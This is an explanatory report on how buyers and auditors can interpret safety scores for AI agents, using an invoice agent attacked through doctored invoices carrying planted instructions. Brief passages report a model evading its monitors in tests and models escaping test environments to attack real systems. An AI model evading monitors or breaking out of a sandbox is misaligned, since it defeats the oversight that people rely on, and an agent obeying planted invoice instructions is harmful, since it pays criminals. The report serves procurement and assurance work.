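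Such a rating can go out of date quickly. Adversa AI justifies the planning score by saying that Gemini doesn't plan several steps on its own. But Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that browses websites, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks. The rating apparently applies to an earlier or more limited product.

A security company benefits when buyers worry about agents, so its rating is best treated as vendor evidence. The rating can suggest good questions, such as whether a doctored invoice could leave instructions in the agent's memory, but it can't replace a test. Google's account of its safeguards is also vendor evidence, because a developer benefits when buyers don't worry. It describes sensible precautions, including requiring the user's confirmation before high-impact actions, but it doesn't measure how often they work.

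### Does candour make a developer look worse?

The developer that publishes the most also gives critics and journalists the most to use. VentureBeat printed the 31.5% figure and the word "hijacked" above its table of browser results for Opus 4.8, although it argued in the article that Anthropic deserved credit for publishing the number. Simula's researchers could find regressions in Anthropic's card because Anthropic had published them.

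OpenAI had a similar experience with Astra. It reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to try, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) covered only the first of these findings, with the words "admits it is better at hiding".

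Publishing nothing can also bring bad publicity. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments. Google called the accusation inaccurate and later published a six-page model card, which one governance expert described to Fortune as "meager". About a year and a half later, Google published 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon. Public criticism may have contributed to the increase in length, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it.

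A developer benefits more easily from reporting its results candidly when they are good, as with those covered in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*. Whether a developer with a mediocre result benefits depends on what buyers assume about companies that publish nothing.

Suppose five vendors sell invoice agents, and doctored invoices succeed against them 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If buyers assume that a silent vendor has no problem, every vendor looks worse after publishing. If buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, they assume a rate of 15.4%, and the three safest vendors gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the two remaining vendors average 30%, so the one at 20% also gains by publishing. Only the worst vendor has a reason to stay silent, so buyers can infer that a silent vendor is the worst.

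This works only if buyers notice when a developer publishes no results, and can understand and compare the figures that are published. In spring 2026 they mostly couldn't, because each developer used its own test, and a vendor could always say that a rival's number measured something else. A shared benchmark weakens that excuse. It also lets competitors publish a result that a developer hasn't published itself, as Anthropic did for Muse Spark, and the developer then has no say in how that result appears.

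If the invoice vendor publishes that its agent passed 90% of the runs with doctored invoices and a rival publishes nothing, buyers can't tell whether the rival's pass rate is 99% or 40%. Preferring the rival because it has reported no failures would reward it for not testing or for withholding its results.

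## How do buyers use the results, and what protects them from overstated claims?

The finance director may see the invoice vendor's 98% on a comparison site, in a security questionnaire, in a bid, in the contract and again at renewal. A buyer can use the figure in different ways at each stage, and can ask for different things alongside it.

### From shortlist to renewal

Public evidence of what private buyers ask for is mostly advice and anecdote. In March 2026 techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, held a half-day workshop for vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers on which questions help a buyer evaluate an AI system. One aim was to separate real evidence from the marketing language that "too often substitutes for it". Some buyers were evidently getting marketing language instead of evidence, but one workshop can't show how many.

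Buyers first use scores to cut a long list of products to a few. Leaderboards such as Microsoft's make this easy because customers can sort models by safety score without speaking to anyone. But a buyer may drop a good product because of its score on an irrelevant test, such as AgentHarm when the agent mainly needs to resist doctored invoices.

The remaining vendors usually fill in a security questionnaire, a standard list of questions about how they protect data and systems. The answer boxes have room for "98% safe" but not for a description of the scenarios, the judge and the ten failures. A buyer can ask for the test report as an attachment and treat the question as unanswered if the vendor gives only a percentage.

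Larger buyers then issue a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out what they need and invites bids. VentureBeat recommends that the RFP require vendors to have tested for prompt injection with an attacker that rewrites its attacks against the model, and to have had someone outside the company try to break it. It also suggests treating an agent as untested if the vendor has no rate for the setting where the buyer will use it.

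A vendor could answer yes to both questions after a weak test. Gray Swan's earlier and later attack programs were both adaptive, but the earlier one succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the later one in 90.93% against the same model. The RFP should also ask how many attempts the attacker had, what it knew, and which system it had practised on.

Before paying, buyers can run an acceptance test on the agent in their own configuration. Suppose the contract requires an attack success rate (ASR) of no more than 2%, and the parties agree that the agent passes if at most two of 100 different doctored invoices succeed. An agent with a true rate of 2% would fail this test about 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would pass about 12% of the time. The parties need to agree on the number of invoices and the pass mark before the test, or they will argue afterwards about whether the result was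 due to chance.

At renewal the buyer can draw on its own experience, but a year with no known successful attacks is limited evidence that the agent is safe. If 24 hostile invoices arrived and none succeeded, the agent's true ASR could still be as high as 12%. The buyer would also have to know that all 24 were hostile, and its count would miss any invoice that fooled both the agent and the staff.

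### What 24 hostile documents can do

Many buyers will want a simple pass threshold, such as an ASR below 5%. Setting it before testing, as VentureBeat advises, stops them from lowering their standards after seeing the results. But a threshold alone doesn't account for how often attackers will try, how skilled they are or what they gain by succeeding.

The expected number of compromises in a year is a simple product:

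expected compromises = hostile documents received × ASR

If 24 hostile documents reach the invoice agent in a year, an ASR of 2% implies 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 expected compromises, or about one every two years. An ASR of 30% implies 7.2 a year. If the documents succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one compromise in the year is 38% at a 2% ASR and over 99.9% at a 30% ASR.

The expected number of compromises is the same even if the documents aren't independent, but the risk is different. Suppose a criminal sends 24 copies of one invoice, which has a 2% chance of being a kind that always works. The company then has a 98% chance of no compromises and a 2% chance of 24.

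Exposure can matter more than the score:

| Hostile documents a year | ASR of 0.5% | ASR of 2% | ASR of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 10 | 150 |

A company that receives 500 hostile documents a year should expect more compromises with the 0.5% agent than a company that receives 24 would with the 2% agent. Few companies know in advance how many they will receive. They can start with an estimate based on the number of fraudulent invoices their staff caught last year, though criminals may send more once they learn that an agent is reading the mail.

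The 2% and the 30% could also describe one agent facing two kinds of attacker. If 22 of the 24 documents use crude, well-known attacks that succeed 2% of the time and two come from skilled criminals who succeed 30% of the time, the expected number of successful attacks is 22 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.04. More than half of that comes from the skilled criminals' two documents, which a static benchmark would have missed.

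Permissions determine what each compromise costs. Suppose agent A has an ASR of 2% and pays invoices automatically, so a successful attack costs €200,000. Agent B has an ASR of 30% but can only prepare payments for a clerk to approve, and each bad one that the clerk catches costs €500 to sort out. With 24 hostile documents a year:

- Agent A's expected loss is 0.48 × €200,000 = €96,000.
- Agent B's expected loss is 7.2 × €500 = €3,600, if the clerk catches everything.

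A 5% threshold would accept A and reject B, even though B is the less expensive agent as long as the clerk misses no more than about 6% of the bad payments. A buyer that relies on human approval therefore needs to test the approval step too.

A buyer can also work backwards from the loss it can accept. If the finance director will tolerate one compromise in ten years and expects 24 hostile documents a year, the ASR must be below 0.1 / 24 = 0.42%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 720 different doctored invoices with no successful attacks, by the rule of three. Limiting the agent's permissions is usually cheaper. If agent A can pay no more than €2,000 without approval, its expected loss from unapproved payments falls from €96,000 to €960 at the same ASR.

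Buyers can't realistically demand an attack success rate of zero. Raconteur reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4%, and no model withstood every attack. Newer models resist attacks much better, but regulated companies should still follow Raconteur's advice to test these systems themselves, as they would other high-risk infrastructure, rather than rely on a trusted vendor for security.

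### What US agencies have to ask for

US federal agencies have some of the most detailed rules on buying AI. The main ones come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency spending and management. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date. It was still current policy in late October 2026, when Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) cited it.

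M-25-22 addresses several of the problems with benchmark scores. Agencies must test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. For their own independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves. That data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, so that the model can't have learned the answers in advance.

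An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then monitor the tests closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". Contracts must describe the vendor's test procedures and must not prevent the agency from sharing the results internally. An invoice vendor that gave an agency only "490 of 500" would fall well short of these requirements.

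The memo has a large gap, however, because it doesn't cover common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is embedded alongside substantial other functions. It would cover an agent sold on its own, but might not cover one added as a new feature to widely sold accounting software. It also excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

A second memo, M-25-21, adds requirements for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. For these uses, OMB requires agencies to test the AI before deployment in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that can't see the model or its code must test it another way, such as by sending test inputs to the service or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back.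 More generally, OMB encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data.

Agencies were still applying M-25-21 in August 2026, when the government's personnel office issued guidance on AI in hiring. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026) explains that the office generally doesn't consider an AI output the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning. This is sensible if officials actually do the review, but it gives agencies a reason to call a hurried approval a review, since doing so could exempt the system from mandatory testing. An agent that pays routine invoices may not count as high-impact even without such a review.

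OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, is the rule most likely to give federal buyers benchmark scores, though it was written for a different purpose. It requires agencies to request model, system or data cards whenever they solicit bids for a large language model. According to the memo, these cards often include benchmark scores. Agencies must also ask for the acceptable use policy, user resources and a way to report bad outputs.

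M-26-04 aims to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so an agency could comply fully without learning how often the agent obeys instructions planted in an invoice. It also lets an agency ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose the controls it has added, including classifiers, system prompts and fine-tuning. This optional request is more useful for security because it would tell a buyer much of what it needs to know about the configuration.

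In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises memo M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must change only where practicable. The Pentagon has since issued standard contract language to carry out the memo, which gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

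### The new GSA clause

The newest US requirement is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after industry heavily criticized two drafts. It applies when GSA buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and the model will receive or produce government data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a deviation from existing regulations, not a final rule as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it. The clause works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

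The clause gives the government the right to run its own automated assessments of the model, including for safety, and to suspend its use at any time. It also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and problems:

| Event | Deadline for the contractor |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's provider announces its retirement | 5 business days after that notice |
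| A material change that weakens safeguards or performance, or increases bias | 7 days |
| A security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that, for systems that work through intermediate steps, as agents do, the clause requires the government to have access to an audit trail and a summary of the steps the system records. After a wrong payment, an agency could use these records to check which invoice the agent had read and which tools it had used. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

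GSA's notice rules would cover some of the changes that make a benchmark result outdated, but this depends on what counts as "material". A vendor might replace the fallback model, consider the change routine and not report it. Mondaq reports that the clause overrides contractors' own commercial terms, which gives the government an advantage most private buyers don't have.

### European clauses and British guidance

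The European Union has published template AI contract terms for public bodies. The current versions date from early 2025, and Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* sets out a full version for AI that counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act and a lighter one for other systems. The buyer of an invoice agent would probably need only the lighter version but could borrow from the full one.

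The full version of the European Commission's model clauses, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), requires the supplier to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test the system against them before delivery. If the buyer asks, the supplier must run the tests in the buyer's environment. The supplier must also hand over technical documentation that includes the test logs and signed, dated test reports.

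The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. It pays for its auditor, and it also covers the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A small town council might never use this right because of the expense, but having it could still make a supplier more careful.

These clauses come closer to covering prompt injection than M-26-04 does. They call for resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the annexes on accuracy and security are largely blank forms, so the buyer has to supply the numbers and describe the attacker, and gains little by writing only "98%". The clauses also let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which a buyer with its own view of acceptable losses would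 want to change.

The UK relies on guidance. The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2025) offers principles for government buyers, and Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* summarises them by procurement stage. The summary puts security testing under contract management, after the buyer has chosen a supplier. Buyers of agents would do better to test earlier, when they can still choose another supplier.

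The UK government's *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* adds that buyers may ask suppliers to declare any AI they use to deliver a service. This matters because a company that outsources its bookkeeping could be relying on an invoice agent it never chose. Crown Commercial Service became the Government Commercial Agency on 1 April 2026, so older documents may use the old name.

### Terms worth putting in a contract

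A private company can copy the best of these terms. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Term | What the invoice contract could require | Closest public model |
|---|---|---|
| Named configuration | Versions of the main and fallback models, system prompt, tools, payment limits and safeguards | EU clauses |
| Test evidence | Logs and a signed report for all 500 runs, and for any other tests of the same product | EU clauses |
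| Right to test | Access for the buyer or its tester, including attacks, before launch and after changes | M-25-22 |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or safeguard setting | GSA clause |
| Notice of faulty tests | A warning if the vendor or its tester later finds a fault that affects the reported results | None; a proposal in SC Media |

The other contract terms depend on the named configuration, because a product can change while its name stays the same. M-25-21 usefully defines a change that matters as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A contract could combine that definition with a list of specific changes, so that the vendor isn't the only one deciding which changes count.

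Many vendors forbid attacks on their systems, so a contract that gives the buyer the right to test should explicitly allow such attacks and say where they may take place. It should also let the buyer share the results with its auditor and insurer. If the buyer tests a copy of the product, the vendor should confirm that the copy has the same safeguards as the live version.

Notice is of little use if the buyer can't act on it. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one falls short. The invoice buyer could ask for the same, along with the right to suspend automatic payments without penalty. M-26-04 suggests making compliance with its requirements "material" to payment. If the finance director is buying partly because of the 98%, the contract could treat that claim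 the same way.

Vendors can promise only what their suppliers allow. An invoice vendor can't give 30 days' notice of a model's retirement if the developer gives the vendor only ten. GSA therefore sets a separate deadline that starts when the developer gives notice. M-26-04 also recognises that companies further from the developer usually have less information to share. A buyer should therefore ask which of the vendor's promises its contract with the developer supports.

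### Learning later that the test was faulty

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposed the last term in the table after several AI tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems through outside companies' test environments. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test conducted with the security company Irregular. The environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, and a made-up target's name matched that of a real website, which the model then attacked.

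Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. A fault in a shared environment can therefore affect several customers, and a contract that covers only incidents in the customer's own test might not require the tester to tell them all. SC Media proposes three protections:

- The tester keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its network access and the model's safeguards.
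- The tester notifies every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test.
- A customer can ask which of its past runs the fault affected.

SC Media mainly discusses tests that escape their environment, but the same protections would help with faults that distort a score. Suppose 100 of the vendor's 500 runs used doctored invoices and ten attacks succeeded, for an ASR of 10%. Months later, the tester finds that the hidden instruction never loaded in 40 of those runs, so the agent had nothing to resist. The correct ASR is 10 out of 60, or about 17%. If nobody recorded which environment each run used, the vendor couldn't make the correction.

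Gray Swan could correct its results for the runs mislabelled as "without thinking" because it knew which runs were affected. One commentator has proposed giving buyers the right to hear about such corrections, but this is not yet an established contract term. Informing buyers would add little work for a careful tester, who should be keeping the necessary records anyway.

### When a true number can be misleading

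Laws on deceptive marketing offer some protection when a contract doesn't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. States have similar laws. Three settlements show how regulators treat AI performance figures, although none involved an agent or a claim about resisting attacks.

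The first concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company over allegations that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose the meaning and calculation method of any metric it advertises, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.

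A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations to support that claim with 95% confidence. It would also need a definition of "severe" and a judge that almost never missed a severe hallucination.

In the second case, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, the same percentage as the invoice vendor's. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado had claimed to develop the tool on a wide range of writing, when the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text. The final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

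The comparison with agents is fairly direct, since a low attack success rate against standard attacks may not carry over to skilled attackers either. If a vendor knowingly lets buyers assume that a figure from one kind of test covers another, the figure's accuracy may not be much of a defence.

Evolv Technologies sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools and other venues. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When the school made the scanner more sensitive, about half of its alarms were false, according to the FTC. A settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts.

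Evolv's customers needed to know two error rates at the same setting. Buyers of an invoice agent need similar information, because a stricter filter can stop more doctored invoices but also block more honest ones. If a vendor advertises its ASR with the filter at its strictest and its processing speed with the filter off, buyers can't expect both results from the same setup.

Cases about software closer to agents have so far been about other kinds of claims. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI that it said could replace human sales staff, but the complaint was mainly about promised earnings and refunds. We can therefore only infer how a regulator would treat a misleading ASR. Settlements also set no binding precedent, because no court decides whether the allegations are true.

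Enforcement usually comes after customers have relied on the claim, and it may not return their money. A buyer is better protected if the claim is part of the contract. Many software contracts exclude earlier promises and sales material, so a figure on the vendor's website may give the buyer no contractual rights. The EU model clauses, by contrast, define a system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's own promotional and sales material. The finance director could go further and attach the vendor's "98% safe" claim to the contract, along with the test report behind it. If the vendor refuses, that is some evidence that it doubts the number.

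## What can an auditor conclude from benchmark results?

An auditor can often confirm that the invoice vendor's agent passed 490 of 500 runs, but shouldn't sign a statement that the agent is "98% safe". An audit opinion is a conclusion about a particular claim, and "safe" is too vague to check.

ISAE 3000 is an international standard that accountants use to examine claims other than past financial statements. The auditor must judge the claim against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The auditor then collects evidence and writes a conclusion.

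To get an auditor's opinion, the invoice vendor would have to rewrite its claim, perhaps like this: "From 2 to 6 March, version 3.1 of the agent, which could propose payments but not make them, passed 490 of 500 runs on our scenario set B." The criteria would be the scenarios, the rule for passing a run, and the rule for counting runs that nobody could score.

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and gives a positive opinion, such as "the vendor's statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the statement was materially wrong. A hurried reader can mistake this limited conclusion for a positive opinion.

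Neither reasonable nor limited assurance is a statistical confidence level. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the agent passed 490 of 500 runs even if its true failure rate was 3.6%, the top of the 95% interval. The opinion would still be correct, because the vendor's claim was only about those 500 runs.

The auditor also has to decide which errors are material. One misjudged run changes the pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so the auditor might tolerate a few. But if the agent paid a criminal in one of those runs, most buyers would want to know.

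### Auditing a process or testing a product

Vendors often answer questions about safety with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, neither of which includes an attack success rate (ASR). ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and governance. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO 42001 doesn't address the agent's behaviour and that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents.

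A vendor could follow its testing procedure perfectly, find that attacks using doctored invoices succeed 30% of the time, have a manager accept the risk, and still keep its certificate. Conversely, a small company with no certificates may sell an agent that resists attacks well.

A process audit can be indirect, as guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, shows. The CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tell auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, and to check that independent audits take place at least once every 12 months. A red-teaming record would satisfy the first step even if the agent had performed disastrously. The CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to examine SOC 2, ISO 42001 or similar reports where applicable, so one certificate may rest partly on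 another, without anyone having attacked the agent.

A process audit is still useful because the vendor's test result applies to only one configuration. Evidence that the vendor reliably tests before each release gives a buyer some reason to expect it to test the next version too. A finance director needs both the test result and evidence of reliable testing.

### Five ways to check 490 out of 500

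An auditor can confirm a vendor's result by checking how the vendor ran its own tests, or can test the agent using independent methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, calls the first a confirmatory assessment and the second a robustness assessment. An auditor can do a confirmatory assessment in four increasingly thorough ways.

| What the auditor does | Access needed | Conclusion it can support |
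|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | The report | The claim is clear and the arithmetic is right |
| Traces the figure to the logs | Logs and a record of every test | The runs took place, and the logs show 490 passes |
| Recomputes it | Full transcripts and the scoring rule | The vendor's rule, correctly applied, gives 490 passes |
| Reruns the test | Scenarios, test code and the same configuration | The result is repeatable |
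| Tests independently | The product and permission to attack it | How the agent performs on tests the vendor didn't choose |

An auditor who only reads the report can find contradictions, such as a stated total of 500 runs above a table that adds up to 480, but can't confirm that any of the runs took place.

The auditor needs to pick some of the 490 claimed passes and look for a dated log of each, with the right version of the agent. The auditor also needs to search the vendor's other records for tests that the claim leaves out. Suppose the 500 runs should have used about 20 million tokens, the units of text that model developers bill for, but the bill for the vendor's test account shows 100 million. The vendor may have used the other 80 million tokens to fix bugs, or it may have run the whole test five times and published the best result.

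To recompute the figure, the auditor has to judge the runs again, because dividing 490 by 500 only checks the arithmetic. Mistakes that favor the vendor are most likely to be among the passes, so the auditor should concentrate on those. If the auditor rejudges a random 60 of the 490 passes and agrees with all of them, as many as 22 of the other 430 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. The correct total could then be as low as 468 passes, or 93.6%. Rejudging all 490 would take about 41 hours at five minutes a log, which is probably worth the time.

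A rerun won't give exactly the same number. If the agent fails 18 times in the auditor's 500 runs, chance could explain the difference from the vendor's ten failures, as it could with the rival agent's 20. But if the rerun uses the same scenarios, the two results should usually be closer than this, so 18 failures would be a reason to ask what had changed. A rerun also repeats the test's faults, such as a hidden instruction that never loads.

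Auditors can sometimes see evidence that buyers can't. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact attack prompts in their jailbreak benchmark because publishing them would help attackers, but they keep the evidence for controlled review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A buyer could reasonably rely on an auditor who had checked that evidence. A buyer has much less to rely on if a vendor says its tests are too sensitive for anyone outside to see.

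Suppose the auditor runs an independent test with 150 new doctored invoices, and 15 succeed. The ASR is 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 16%. The vendor's statement about its 500 runs may still be true, since most of them may have used ordinary invoices. The auditor can confirm that statement and also report that the agent is much more vulnerable to doctored invoices than "98% safe" suggests, which checking the vendor's figure alone would not have shown.

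### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
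| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Requests to several versions of the system, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
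| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests and some red teaming but relies heavily on what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor also reproduces a sample of the company's internal tests and checks that the system it is auditing is the one customers use. An AAL-2 audit can therefore detect when a company reports only its favourable results, which an AAL-1 audit might miss.

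Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some professions wouldn't call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They also call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

Few vendors of invoice agents could pay for even the lowest level, but the paper's warning about "abstraction errors" still applies to them. An auditor makes such an error by examining one part of a company and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a vendor's standard agent can only propose payments, but versions built for large customers can also edit suppliers' bank details. An accurate audit of the standard agent could still mislead those customers. Safe components can also form an unsafe product. For example, a model that refuses harmful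 requests in a chat may help carry them out when an agent breaks the work into many innocent-looking steps.

An auditor with deep access could leak the trade secrets of the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments, which would protect the company's information and stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. One such system, PySyft, has had trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For an invoice agent, a confidentiality agreement and a test copy on the vendor's premises would probably be enough.

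The paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get the evidence they need. A report on the invoice agent should therefore state whether the vendor refused to show its logs. If the report doesn't mention the logs, a buyer shouldn't take that as approval.

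### AIUC-1, a certificate that includes attacks

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for them. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Most are safeguards, policies or records that the vendor must have, but several require qualified third parties to test the agent:

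| Control | What the third party tests | How often |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to hostile inputs, including prompt injection | No interval in LatticeFlow's wording |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice or deception | At least every three months |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose | At least every three months |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the company has defined | At least every three months |
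| D002 | Invented information | At least every three months |
| D004 | Tool calls, including unauthorised actions | At least every three months |

For the invoice agent, B001 and D004 matter most, because a doctored invoice is a hostile input and a payment is a tool call. These controls are much closer to what the finance director needs than ISO 42001 or SOC 2. But none of the 49 controls, as LatticeFlow words them, sets a maximum attack success rate. Two certified agents could have very different rates, so a buyer still has to ask for the results.

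UiPath, which sells business automation software, announced that evaluators had tested its products across more than 2,000 risk scenarios. A buyer comparing certified vendors also needs to know how many failures there were and what happened in them.

Sigman (2026) says in *What is AIUC-1?* that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, helps the vendor fix them, and then attacks the agent, after which the evidence is audited. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the first accredited auditor. According to Schellman's announcement (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the report. Another auditor, BSI, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A well-known auditor's name on the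 certificate therefore doesn't mean that this auditor attacked the agent.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, although AIUC retests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Documents alone can satisfy the requirement for some controls that depend on judgement, and a buyer should ask which controls were met that way.

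### The Cloud Security Alliance's levels

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has an assurance programme, STAR for AI, with a public registry of companies. According to the CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the programme's levels differ greatly in how much anyone outside the company checks.

- **Level 1** is a self-assessment. The vendor fills in a questionnaire about its controls, and no third party audits the answers.
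- **Level 1 with "Valid-AI-ted"** adds an automated check of the questionnaire and a badge, but still no third-party audit.
- **Level 2** involves an independent assessment. It builds on ISO 42001, SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

A buyer can't tell from a "STAR for AI" listing alone whether anyone has checked the vendor's answers. Even Level 2 is mainly a process audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) add AI-specific controls to an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 audit. This improves on the ISO certificate alone, but the listing still doesn't give an attack success rate.

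Since June 2026, companies in the registry that also hold AIUC-1 can display an AIUC-1 mark there, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2026). A buyer can conclude from the mark that somebody has tested an agent, but the mark isn't an independent endorsement of AIUC-1, because the CSA helped develop that standard.

### Who pays the auditor?

In most of these schemes, the company that wants the certificate pays for it and chooses the auditor. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason not to disappoint the client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies also paid the credit rating agencies that rated them, and many ratings turned out to be inflated. Zeltser makes this comparison for AIUC-1 and adds that some audit firms have damaged SOC 2's credibility by promising quick and easy reports.

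AIUC has more roles than a rating agency did. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. It also helps vendors fix their gaps before testing them, so it is partly checking its own work. Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and consulting for this reason. Two of their co-authors work for AIUC, including its co-founder Rajiv Dattani. Being listed as an author doesn't imply endorsing every claim in the paper, but the company almost certainly knows about the principle.

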